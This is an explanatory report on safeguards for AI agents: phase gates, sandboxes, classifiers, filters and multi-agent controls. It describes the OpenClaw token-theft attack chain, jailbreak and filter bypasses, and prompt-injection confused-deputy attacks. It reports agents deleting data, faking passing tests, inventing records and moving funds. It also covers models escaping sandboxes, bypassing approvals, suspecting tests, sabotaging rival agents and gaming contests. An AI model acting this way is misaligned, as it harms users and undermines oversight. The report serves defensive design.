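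Products didn't immediately adopt the changes to the specification. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* noted that developers had implemented the June version more widely than the November one, and advised anyone building a server to check which version its clients supported. In July 2026, authorization was still optional in the Model Context Protocol specification, although servers that use HTTP and support authorization should follow the standard.

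The changelogs list fixes rather than incidents, so they don't show how much harm the gap caused, if any. Waiting four months for a common standard looks reasonable for local servers. But a login and limited permissions are basic controls for servers on the internet, and the protocol could have required them before anyone connected remotely, as a phase gate based on who can reach the server.

### AutoGen moves code into Docker

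AutoGen is Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents, some of which run code that others write. Until version 0.2.8, in January 2024, it ran this code directly on the user's machine by default. Microsoft's *Code execution in docker* (2024) acknowledges that new users could easily overlook the risk.

Since that version, AutoGen has run the code in a Docker container by default. If Docker isn't running, AutoGen stops with an error, and the user has to start Docker or explicitly choose to run code locally. Microsoft didn't attribute the change to any accident, so it may have added this safeguard before any serious harm occurred.

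Docker was a basic protection that users could already turn on, but they had to know that they should. After the default changed, Docker was on unless users deliberately turned it off. This was also a breaking change, since programs written for the old default could fail on machines without Docker.

Under the new default, the container protected the user's other files better than any data inside it, because tasks could still require network access. Microsoft's example, for instance, asks the agents to plot this year's share prices for two companies.

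### OpenClaw's defaults moved in both directions

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands on its owner's computer, launched in November 2025 and spread quickly. In late January 2026, security researchers at DepthFirst found a serious flaw in it, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*.

The flaw was in OpenClaw's control page, which the owner opens in a browser. A link could tell this page which gateway to connect to, the gateway being the program that passes commands to the agent. The page didn't check the address. It connected at once and sent the owner's saved access token along. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains what an attacker could do after an owner clicked on a malicious link:

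1. Receive the token at the attacker's own address.
2. Use it to connect to the owner's real gateway.
3. Change the settings for the sandbox and the tools.
4. Run commands on the owner's computer.

Setting the gateway to accept only local connections didn't help, because the attack started in the owner's browser. The sandbox wasn't a reliable defence either, because the attacker could use the stolen token to change the sandbox settings. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, shortly before the details became public. The advisory describes what an attacker could do but doesn't give the number of people attacked.

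Checking the address, or asking the owner before connecting to a new gateway, would have been enough here, and both are ordinary web security measures rather than AI-specific guardrails. A team focused on what its agent might do wrong can easily neglect the web page that controls the agent.

OpenClaw tightened other defaults in the following months. In release notes for a test version at the end of March, OpenClaw (2026) reports that installing a plugin now fails if a scan finds dangerous code or can't finish, unless the user forces the installation. The gateway also began to require a token for some local connections that it had previously accepted automatically.

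But OpenClaw's default for running commands seems to have become looser. An April 2026 copy of its *Exec approvals* describes running commands on the owner's machine without approval as "now the default", which suggests that an earlier version was stricter. OpenClaw still listed this as the default in about May.

OpenClaw later added an optional mode in which approved commands run immediately and a second model reviews the rest. The reviewer can allow a low-risk command once, and anything uncertain goes to a person. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* says the developers were testing this mode in public and were not changing the default yet, partly to preserve users' choice. They describe the no-approval mode as useful in environments that are already trusted or sandboxed. As the default, though, it also applies to people who haven't set up a sandbox.

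By July, OpenClaw's documentation stated that if a command needs approval and nobody is available to give it, OpenClaw blocks the command unless the owner has chosen otherwise. This is a sensible default, but it makes no difference to users in the no-approval mode, where commands don't need approval.

### Counting incidents

Five cases can't show how often agents cause harm, and people chose to write about them because something went wrong. A larger collection comes from the data-security company Cyera. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, the security press and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system did direct harm without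 an outside attacker.

The collection is useful for finding kinds of failure, but its totals are unreliable. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They also list three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill. This could be a coincidence, or they may have counted the same incident more than once.

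People can also keep repeating early reports after they have been corrected. In late May, about a month after Railway announced the recovery, Halamish and Tokarev wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some data. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also lists significant data loss. A user in the middle of an accident can't know how it will end, so a collection that records the first account will tend to overstate the harm.

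Other biases make the total too low. Halamish and Tokarev point out that companies can hide leaked passwords and excessive permissions, or may never notice them. A deleted database is harder to hide, so the share of deletions in the collection is a poor guide to their share of all accidents.

The biggest gap is that nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so a team can't use the collection to estimate the chance of an accident when deciding how long a safeguard can wait. The 188 harmful sessions would be about 1 in 53,000 if companies ran 10 million agent sessions over the period, but about 1 in 5.3 million if they ran a billion.

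The same problem affects the trend. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They plausibly link the rise to companies adopting coding agents. More use would produce more accidents even if each session had become safer, and growing interest would lead people to report more of them.

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series written for the launch of Agent Guardian, the company's security product for agents. Readers can look up many of the cases, but Cyera's interest in selling the product is a reason to be careful with the conclusion that companies greatly underestimate the danger.

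### Surveys of permissions and isolation

Surveys include companies that have had no accidents. The technology publication VentureBeat surveyed companies in July 2026. Its *Agentic security* reports that about two-thirds enforced limits on what agents could do while they were running, but fewer than one in five isolated their riskiest agents. Credential sharing affected nearly two-thirds of companies' groups of agents.

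Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026), a post by a company that sells code checking, gives more exact figures of 65% and 18%. It also reports that 58% of the 53 companies that enforced permissions without isolating agents had an incident or a near miss. Hyrax doesn't give the rate for companies that did isolate their agents, so the 58% doesn't prove that companies need isolation as well as permissions. VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* reported a rate of 54% among all companies in an earlier round of the survey. The difference is small for a group of only 53 companies, whose true rate could easily be anywhere from 45% to 71%.

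Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. Careful companies could look worse because an accident may have led them to isolate their agents, or because good monitoring lets them notice incidents that others miss.

Other surveys give very different totals. The security vendor Zenity paid for Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* cites a survey by the software company Gravitee. AAP published the results of an Economist Enterprise study supported by Rubrik, which sells data protection.

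| Survey | Companies or respondents reporting a problem | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 47% | A security incident involving an agent in the past year |
| VentureBeat, earlier round | 54% | A confirmed incident or a near miss |
| Gravitee | 88% | Agent security incidents in the past 12 months |
| Economist Enterprise | 98% | Any disruptive incident related to an agent |

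The range from 47% to 98% probably reflects differences in the questions and respondents more than differences in safety. For example, a near miss might be an agent asking for a file it shouldn't have, and a disruptive incident might be an hour's delay. The surveys are better evidence of which controls companies say they have. VentureBeat's result on controls is at least plausible, since isolation usually takes more work than setting permissions.

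### Which accidents needed more than a basic control?

Cyera's cases are better evidence of which controls were missing than of how often incidents happen. Of the 137 incidents with real damage, 65 were deletions, and Halamish and Tokarev blame most of these on coding agents that ran without a confirmation step. Confirmation alone may not protect users well, since the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved many dangerous commands. Restricting the agent to a copy of the data would have been better protection in many of these cases, as it would have been for Replit.

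Basic limits would also have prevented most of the runaway bills. One coding agent kept retrying a failed step and spent $4,200 in three hours. A spending cap outside the agent's control would have ended the session early. Amazon had a more complicated accident. An internal agent troubleshooting a production system chose to delete and recreate part of it, causing an outage of about 13 hours. Denying the agent permission to delete would have prevented this, but might also have blocked some legitimate repairs.

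Access limits are less helpful when the harmful action resembles the job. One user reported that Claude Code, when asked to close a single position on a cryptocurrency exchange, also moved about 1,446 USDT (roughly $1,446) from the user's ordinary wallet to a wallet for riskier trades. The agent needed access to the account to be useful. A key that permitted trades but not transfers would have been enough to prevent this, if the exchange offered one. Otherwise, the team would have needed an action classifier. The user's report is the only account of the incident.

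Another 23 incidents involved damage that nobody saw at first, such as made-up records or tests that appeared to pass while the code was broken. A sandbox doesn't detect a false result, and a backup helps only if somebody discovers the error while a good copy still exists. To catch this kind of damage, teams need to check the work separately, for example by running the tests outside the agent's environment instead of accepting its report that they passed.

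## What evidence should a team have before it gives an agent more freedom?

Separate checks on an agent's work also give a team a record to consult when deciding whether to give the agent more freedom. A phase gate makes that decision depend on conditions the team wrote down in advance. Without one, a team may widen the agent's access after a few good weeks, which are weak evidence about rare accidents.

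The requirements for giving an agent more freedom should cover the team's controls as well as the agent's record. For example, before a team lets its pull-request agent merge small fixes without a reviewer, it might require that the sandbox has passed a test, that someone has recently restored the repository from a backup, and that the log contains every change. It might also require 400 pull requests in a row in which reviewers found nothing harmful. The team can check the controls in an afternoon, but building up the record may take months.

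### Published ladders of autonomy

Some papers arrange gates in levels, so that an agent gains freedom one level at a time. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) defines five readiness levels for agents in companies. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) defines four stages, which roughly match the upper levels of *CAGE-1*.

| Level in Sure | What the agent may do | Closest stage in Cheng and colleagues |
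|---|---|---|
| 0, experimental | Run in a sandbox, without production access, sensitive data or tools that change anything | None |
| 1, assisted | Find and summarize approved information | Assisted |
| 2, supervised | Prepare actions for a person to approve | Collaborative |
| 3, controlled | Carry out limited actions within set rules | Supervised autonomy |
| 4, assured | Run approved workflows under continuous monitoring | Governed autonomy |

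Taken literally, level 0's ban on changes would rule out a coding agent that edits a disposable copy of a project. The ban makes more sense if it covers only changes outside the sandbox.

To decide whether an agent is ready for production, Sure scores it from 0 to 4 in 12 areas, such as tool safety and behaviour after a failure. A score of 1 means a control depends on manual work, and 2 means the company has documented it but not consistently automated it. At 3, software enforces the control while the agent runs. At 4, the company also monitors it and can replay its decisions. An agent needs at least a 3 in every high-risk area. The high-risk areas depend on the agent, since one that issues refunds can do more harm than one that summarizes a public help page.

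In one of Sure's examples, an agent receives a request to pay a vendor $75,000, but company policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The agent may prepare the payment, but the system has to hold it and record why. The evaluator then adds the approval and repeats the request, which should now succeed. Without this second step, a system that blocked every payment would pass the test. Software can enforce the approval requirement, but it can't ensure that the approver read the request.

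Cheng and colleagues are much less specific. They want agents to advance based on "demonstrated reliability", alignment and operational safety, but they don't give a number of tasks or an acceptable failure rate.

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, offer a checklist instead of levels. Before launch, a team should record the agent's trajectories, which are its reasoning steps, tool calls and their results, and work with experts in the field to identify likely failures. It should set acceptance criteria that cover results over repeated runs, because an agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. It should also test whole workflows in a copy of the production system and decide which actions people must review. After launch, the team should set alerts for signs such as repeated failed steps, and match users' complaints to the recorded trajectories.

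Huo and colleagues acknowledge that no widely accepted standard exists for how much testing is enough. They cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered security, performance, privacy or similar requirements. An agent in such a project could therefore pass every test, and its developers would still know little about its safety.

None of the three papers tests whether its method reduces harm. Sure's payment example compares scores with and without the framework, but the scenario is invented. Sure suggests trying the framework on three to five agents to see whether it raises useful questions, which wouldn't measure harm either. Cheng and colleagues describe their email agent example as an illustration rather than an evaluation. Huo and colleagues cite research on individual testing methods, but not on the checklist as a whole. Because accidents are rare, a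 proper test would compare many teams with and without gates. For now, the ladders are useful lists of things to check, but reaching level 3 isn't evidence that an agent is safe.

### How many clean runs are enough?

A team can use statistics to calculate the number that the ladders leave out. Suppose each action has the same probability p of causing harm, independent of the others. The chance of n actions in a row without harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

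A team needs about 30,000 consecutive actions without harm to show that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 actions. If the true rate were higher, a harmless run this long would happen less than 5% of the time.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.74/n, so the team would need about 47,000 actions, including the one that failed. Two failures raise the requirement to about 63,000. After fixing the cause of a failure, the team can reasonably start counting again from zero if the fix removes a whole class of failures, for example by taking away the agent's permission to delete. If the fix only prevents an exact repeat, the team could keep restarting until it got a clean run by luck.

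The same method works for sessions. The table shows the results for the two break-even accident rates from the earlier example of a postponed action classifier, and for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Accident rate to rule out | Clean sessions needed | Time at 200 sessions a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 125 (with backups) | 375 | About 2 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Almost 3 years |
| 1 in 12,500 (without backups) | 37,500 | About 3.6 years |

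Backups therefore reduce both the damage from an accident and the evidence a team needs. A small team can't realistically prove that its agent almost never fails, but it can make most failures minor enough that two weeks of testing is sufficient.

The rate of harmful events also depends on whether a team counts per action or per session. If an agent takes 50 actions per session, a rate of 1 in 10,000 actions is about 1 in 200 sessions. If the team's checks catch only half of all harmful events, the bound after a clean run doubles from 3/n to 6/n. A team could easily miss damage such as invented records and tests that wrongly appear to pass, and count the run as clean.

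### What breaks the calculation

The 30,000 actions are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands a task at the start of a session may repeat the mistake throughout, while an easy task may produce 100 safe actions in a row. A standard correction divides the total number of actions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of actions per session and ρ measures how alike actions in the same session are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 300 sessions of 100 actions each and ρ = 0.1, the 30,000 actions count as about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900.

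A team also learns little about attacks from clean runs if nobody attacked the agent during them. Even a test that includes attacks can understate the risk if it counts only single attempts. Anthropic reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, but in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt. A team that expects persistent attackers should measure how often at least one attempt in a series succeeds.

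A small test can easily miss rare unwanted behaviour. In its account of testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, a team that examined 1,000 completions would have about a 90% chance of seeing no such actions, but an agent that produced 1,000 completions a day would take one of these actions about every ten days.

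The calculation also doesn't account for how severe the harm is. A bound of 1 in 10,000 may be fine for spoiling a draft, but not for deleting a company's only customer database. The team could never collect enough clean runs to show that the worst outcomes are rare enough, so it needs a control that makes them impossible or recoverable.

An agent's track record may no longer apply after its model or tools change. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But newer models don't improve in every way. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent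 Claude models.

New models also arrive faster than a small team can collect evidence. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 about 12 weeks later and Fable 5.2 about 10 weeks after that. A team that ran 200 sessions a week and upgraded at each release would get at most 2,400 sessions with each version, enough for a bound of about 1 in 800. The team could stay on an older version for longer, or rerun a fixed set of difficult cases after each upgrade to look for large changes. Evidence from the previous version may still be useful if the team has reason to think the change is small.

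Finally, a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. More test runs wouldn't fix this, because the model could suspect those too. The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 could be too low for this reason. Evidence from restricted real use is therefore valuable, provided the sandbox and other limits work even if the model behaves worse than in testing.

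### Claude Code's route to auto mode

Anthropic changed Claude Code's safeguards in several steps and published different evidence at each one. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but asked before writing files, running shell commands or using the network. Anthropic reports that users developed approval fatigue within weeks.

| Date | Change | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | An optional sandbox, as a research preview | 84% fewer permission prompts inside Anthropic |
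| March 2026 | A preview of auto mode, first on the Team plan | Error rates on real tool calls, real overeager actions and artificial attacks |
| August 2026 | Auto mode by default on the Pro, Max and Team plans | A study of paid testers, outside attack tests and a comparison of flagged sessions |
| October 2026 | Announcement that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans | No new figures |

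The evidence for the sandbox measured convenience, not safety. This was acceptable because the sandbox was optional and added a limit that the operating system enforced. Anthropic also published the code, so outsiders could inspect it.

Auto mode needed stronger evidence because it removed a person's approval. The preview began on 24 March (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Auto mode for Claude Code*, gave no error rates but recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. Anthropic's engineering account reported the rates, including a 17% miss rate based on only 52 examples. Given that result, a preview that users had to turn on themselves was reasonable.

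Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tested whether it was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. The comparison is fair because most people used Claude Code that way, but it sets a low standard. Meeting it didn't show that the remaining risk was acceptable for a user with no backups. Anthropic had recommended isolation for the preview, yet Claude Code's own sandbox was still off by default after auto mode became the default.

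Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual subscribers first. It initially kept the mode optional for Enterprise and API customers so that their administrators could review the change. Limiting who gets a new default first is sensible because a problem then affects fewer people, but individual subscribers have no administrator to review the change for them.

The October step had the weakest published support. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but notes that the published data cover only Claude Code. Work in an office app may include sending emails or editing shared documents, and version control can't undo a sent email. A classifier's error rates on shell commands are a poor guide to its error rates on such actions, so a team should collect new evidence before extending the default.

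The models behind auto mode were also changing. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the new model could still sometimes bypass approvals and auto mode's classifiers. August's injection tests had used earlier models, and Anthropic acknowledged that its main behavioural audit gave it less insight into very long tasks.

### Fable 5's strict filters

Anthropic took the opposite course with Claude Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026 with deliberately strict filters against misuse. The filters target users who want help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, rather than an agent's own mistakes. In April, Anthropic had withheld a similar model, Mythos Preview, from the general public because of its hacking ability.

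When a filter flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said at launch that the filters were stricter than ideal but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the filters include a safety margin. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so someone who finds a minor way around the filters is likely to reach only those requests and not the dangerous ones.

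Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of harmful uses. They found none, though Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. This is useful evidence, but it is less precise than a series of independent trials with no failures, because more skilled attackers might find a universal jailbreak in another 1,000 hours.

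Anthropic then loosened the filters in stages. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the biology filter's rules with expert advice, retrained the filter, and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. In August, these changes reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%.

In September, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them. This and other changes reduced interventions by the cybersecurity filters by about 60% per session in Claude Code. Anthropic first had two outside organizations test the filters and the security company Gray Swan run automated attacks on them. It reported no evidence of a jailbreak in its most serious class. Fable 5.2 followed in November with about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic said the filters were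 just as robust, according to Help Net Security.

These figures measure how much less often the filters interrupted users, but not how much of the change came from better accuracy. A filter that ignored more requests would also block less often. The best evidence for loosening would be the share of dangerous requests the filter missed before and after, measured on the same cases. Anthropic's statements about robustness address this, but they are less informative than a miss rate.

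### When to start strict

Strict filters let Anthropic learn without waiting for disasters, because users complain immediately about an excessive safeguard but not about a missing one. The developer can use reports of harmless questions that triggered a filter to decide what to loosen. This works only if users know that a filter has intervened. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic had planned to degrade some answers about developing AI models without telling users, but after an outcry it dropped the secrecy within about a day.

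Starting strict makes most sense when a single miss could be catastrophic and people are likely to attack the system from the first day. It is also easier when false alarms do little harm. A blocked Fable user still gets an answer from another capable model, which is much better than a refusal. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay Fable's general release by weeks or months until it had more precise filters.

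Strict safeguards can still drive users away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If customers move to a product with weaker safeguards, strict filters may reduce one company's risk more than they reduce total risk.

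Adding controls step by step makes more sense when damage is small and reversible, such as when an agent edits a disposable copy of a project. A strict classifier there would mostly block useful work, and the team would learn little from the classifier's mistakes that it couldn't learn more easily from logs.

Claude Code also began with a strict rule, but its users could click through the permission prompts or turn them off, whereas Fable's users can't turn off its filters. A team that wants to start with strict limits should choose ones that people can't easily remove, such as a closed network connection or a read-only database account.

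A team can also let more people receive an agent's results before it lets them use the agent directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that malicious users can try to steer a model they use directly, but have much less opportunity to do so if they receive only a specific output, such as a software patch. Similarly, a company could have its agent prepare a weekly report from customer records long before it let every employee question the agent about those records.

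### When to move an agent back

Fable also shows what can happen when nobody has agreed on the conditions for withdrawing access. Three days after its launch, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's filters and found software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

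It is unclear how serious the bypass was. In one case Fable wrote code to exploit a vulnerability, but Anthropic found that every other model it tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic restored general access to Fable on 1 July.

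Anthropic then proposed four criteria for rating a bypass:

- how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily others could discover it

A small team can ask similar questions about its own agent. If a trick makes the agent reveal a harmless setting, the team can leave the fix for routine maintenance. If a published prompt makes the agent upload customer files on the first try, the team should close the network connection that day.

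Rollback conditions are easiest to apply if the team sets them before anything goes wrong. For ordinary accidents, it can use the same statistics it used for the gate. Suppose the team with backups tolerates an accident in up to 1 in 125 sessions. After three accidents in 1,000 sessions, the 95% upper bound is about 1 in 129, just within the limit. A fourth accident in those sessions would raise the bound to about 1 in 109. The team would no longer have the confidence it required and should move the agent back.

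Some failures justify moving the agent back to an earlier phase the first time they happen, even if they cause no harm. If an agent reaches the production database from a test environment, the separation between them has failed, and earlier clean runs are no longer evidence that the separation works. A team may also move the agent back if the logs stop recording or a backup turns out to be unusable. The team should repeat the gate review when it changes the model, adds a tool or opens the agent to a new group of users, though the agent may not need to return to the first phase.

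A control can also weaken gradually as people work around it. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code users with a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A team that justified an agent's access on the grounds that people approve its commands should track these rules and reconsider the access once most commands no longer need approval.

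Huo and colleagues suggest trying to correct a failing agent before rolling it back, for instance by asking it to reflect on its error and try again. This is sensible when a test fails or the agent picks the wrong file, but risky after a suspected prompt injection, because the agent keeps its access while an attacker may still be influencing it. The team should then revoke the agent's credentials before investigating.

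The team can sometimes withdraw a single permission instead of undoing a whole phase. If an agent misuses its permission to merge changes, for example, the team can remove that permission and still let the agent open pull requests. If the cause is unclear, it is safer to return to the last phase whose controls the team has tested. This works only if the old arrangement still exists, so the team should keep the earlier settings and practise returning to them before people depend on the agent's new powers.

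## What new safeguards do teams of agents need?

Good evidence that one agent is safe may no longer hold once it works with other agents. Suppose one agent can read customer records but has no network connection, and another can browse the web but can't open the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can if the first agent can message the second. Testing each agent separately would miss this danger because it comes from the link between them.

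*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes many failures of this kind. Several can happen without an attacker or a badly behaved model. The report cites Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found that roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, such as an agent withholding a fact or failing to ask for clarification. It lists possible controls for each failure but doesn't prescribe any, because the right choice depends on how much harm the failure could do and what each control costs.

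### What delegation hides

When an orchestrator starts a subagent, it writes the subagent's instructions, which appear where a user's request normally would. Suppose the orchestrator, without being asked, tells a subagent to delete an old database. The instruction would look like a user's request to the subagent and to any classifier that reads only the subagent's conversation. If that classifier is meant to check each action against the user's wishes, it would instead check the deletion against the orchestrator's instructions.

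Anthropic therefore has Claude Code's classifier check a delegated task before the subagent starts and after it finishes. The classifier first compares the task with what the real user wrote, and it can refuse the task. While the subagent works, its tool calls go through the same checks as the orchestrator's. The classifier then reviews everything the subagent did, since a prompt injection on a web page could have hijacked it halfway through a harmless task. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code still passes the results to the orchestrator, but adds a warning.

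The check on return is the weaker of the two because the orchestrator may ignore the warning, and the check can't undo anything the subagent has already sent or deleted. But passing the results on with a warning means a false alarm doesn't waste an hour of work. If the orchestrator can take irreversible steps, a team could hold flagged results until a person has looked at them.

Results can also be wrong without an attack. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organize an event, then asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly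 told them it didn't exist.

An action classifier would have had no reason to block an empty file. A label showing the file's creator and source might have prevented the confusion. Adding an agent to criticize the finished work is probably less useful. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak (2025), who studied chains of agents that planned, carried out and criticized a task. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

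Agents can avoid some misunderstandings by passing each other forms instead of free text. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks an office chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot forwards the request as a sentence. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the blank fields for airport and cabin class would prompt the booking agent to ask. A form also leaves less room for a prompt injection if software rejects anything in the cabin-class field that isn't a cabin class.

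### Permissions that add up

An agent can exceed its permissions by asking another agent to act for it. Suppose a subagent that reads bug reports can't publish code, but a deployment agent can. An attacker hides an instruction in a bug report that gets the subagent to ask the deployment agent to release a "fix". If the deployment agent complies, the attacker has published code through a subagent that had no permission to publish it.

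Security engineers call the deployment agent in this example a confused deputy. The problem is older than AI agents, but Reid and colleagues consider language models especially susceptible because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. If every agent does what any other agent asks, each one effectively has the permissions of the whole team.

To prevent this, Reid and colleagues suggest narrowing permissions each time an agent delegates work. A subagent should receive only the permissions its part of the task requires, and never more than those of the agent that started it. Software should also check each sensitive action against what the user or company currently allows, because a request from another agent doesn't prove that anyone authorized it. This check matters most in long jobs, where a person may withdraw a permission after the orchestrator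 has already passed it down.

The software company Red Hat (2026) argues that splitting work among agents can be a safeguard. In its example, an agent that investigates a fault in an online checkout needs performance measurements, logs and written procedures, each from a different system. A sandbox around a single agent has to allow access to all three systems. With three agents, each sandbox can allow access to just one, so an attacker who hijacks the log-reading agent can't reach the other systems through it. But the orchestrator, which combines the agents' findings, may see everything, so it should have no open route to the internet.

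As with a single agent, the credentials should stay outside the sandboxes. Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service for running agents unattended, uses a proxy to add credentials, but the proxy covers only MCP tools and supported API calls, according to Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026). Developers therefore have to check how their agents log in to everything else.

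### Three agents on one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what happened when agents received incompatible instructions. The researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite a web service's Python backend, the part that runs on the server, each in a different language. Each copy had its own virtual machine, but the backend was on a fourth that all three could change. At first, none of them knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and watched each for four hours.

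With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained their conflicting instructions and asked for a person to step in.

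The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of those episodes one agent took control by force before giving it back. In several others, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best. The agent using Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losers gave up on what their users had asked for. Settling the conflict this way is much better than sabotage, but no user had agreed to it.

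These percentages don't predict how often real agents will fight, since the researchers created the conflict deliberately and every agent in an episode was a copy of one model. Still, Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Ordinary limits on permissions would have prevented much of the damage, because the agents needed administrator rights on the shared server to lock each other out. Developers could instead give each agent its own copy of the code and let only a separate program install an approved version. The three instructions would then have produced three proposals for a person to choose from.

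Separate workspaces don't help when agents compete for something they have to share. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Each request was harmless by itself, so a classifier that judged them separately could have allowed them all.

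Limits on individual agents don't solve this. If each subagent may spend $10, an orchestrator that starts 1,000 of them can spend $10,000. The whole job should therefore have one budget that every subagent draws on. Reid and colleagues also suggest capping how many subagents run at once and how often they call outside services.

Stopping the orchestrator should stop everything it started, including subagents started by other subagents. Otherwise, some may keep working unsupervised. A time limit on each subagent stops any that miss the stop signal.

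### When the group knows less than its members

Several agents reviewing a decision may do worse than one. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options in areas such as hiring, investment and property. The facts that all four agents had favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held private facts that should have decided the matter. In each of 400 episodes per model, the agents discussed the choice and then voted.

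| | Share of correct choices |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | Nearly 100% |
| Four Mythos 5 agents | About 85% |
| Four agents of any other model tested | 17–36% |

Most of the groups were right less than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss, because the discussion reinforced the misleading facts that everyone already had.

A safety review could fail in the same way. Suppose one of four reviewing agents has read a file showing that a "test" database holds real orders. If it doesn't mention this, or gives in to the other three, the group will approve deleting the database. A team can avoid this by letting any one reviewer block a dangerous action, though this causes more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of the others, the four together would block about 1.6%. Reid and colleagues also suggest hiding the other agents'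 answers until each agent has given its own.

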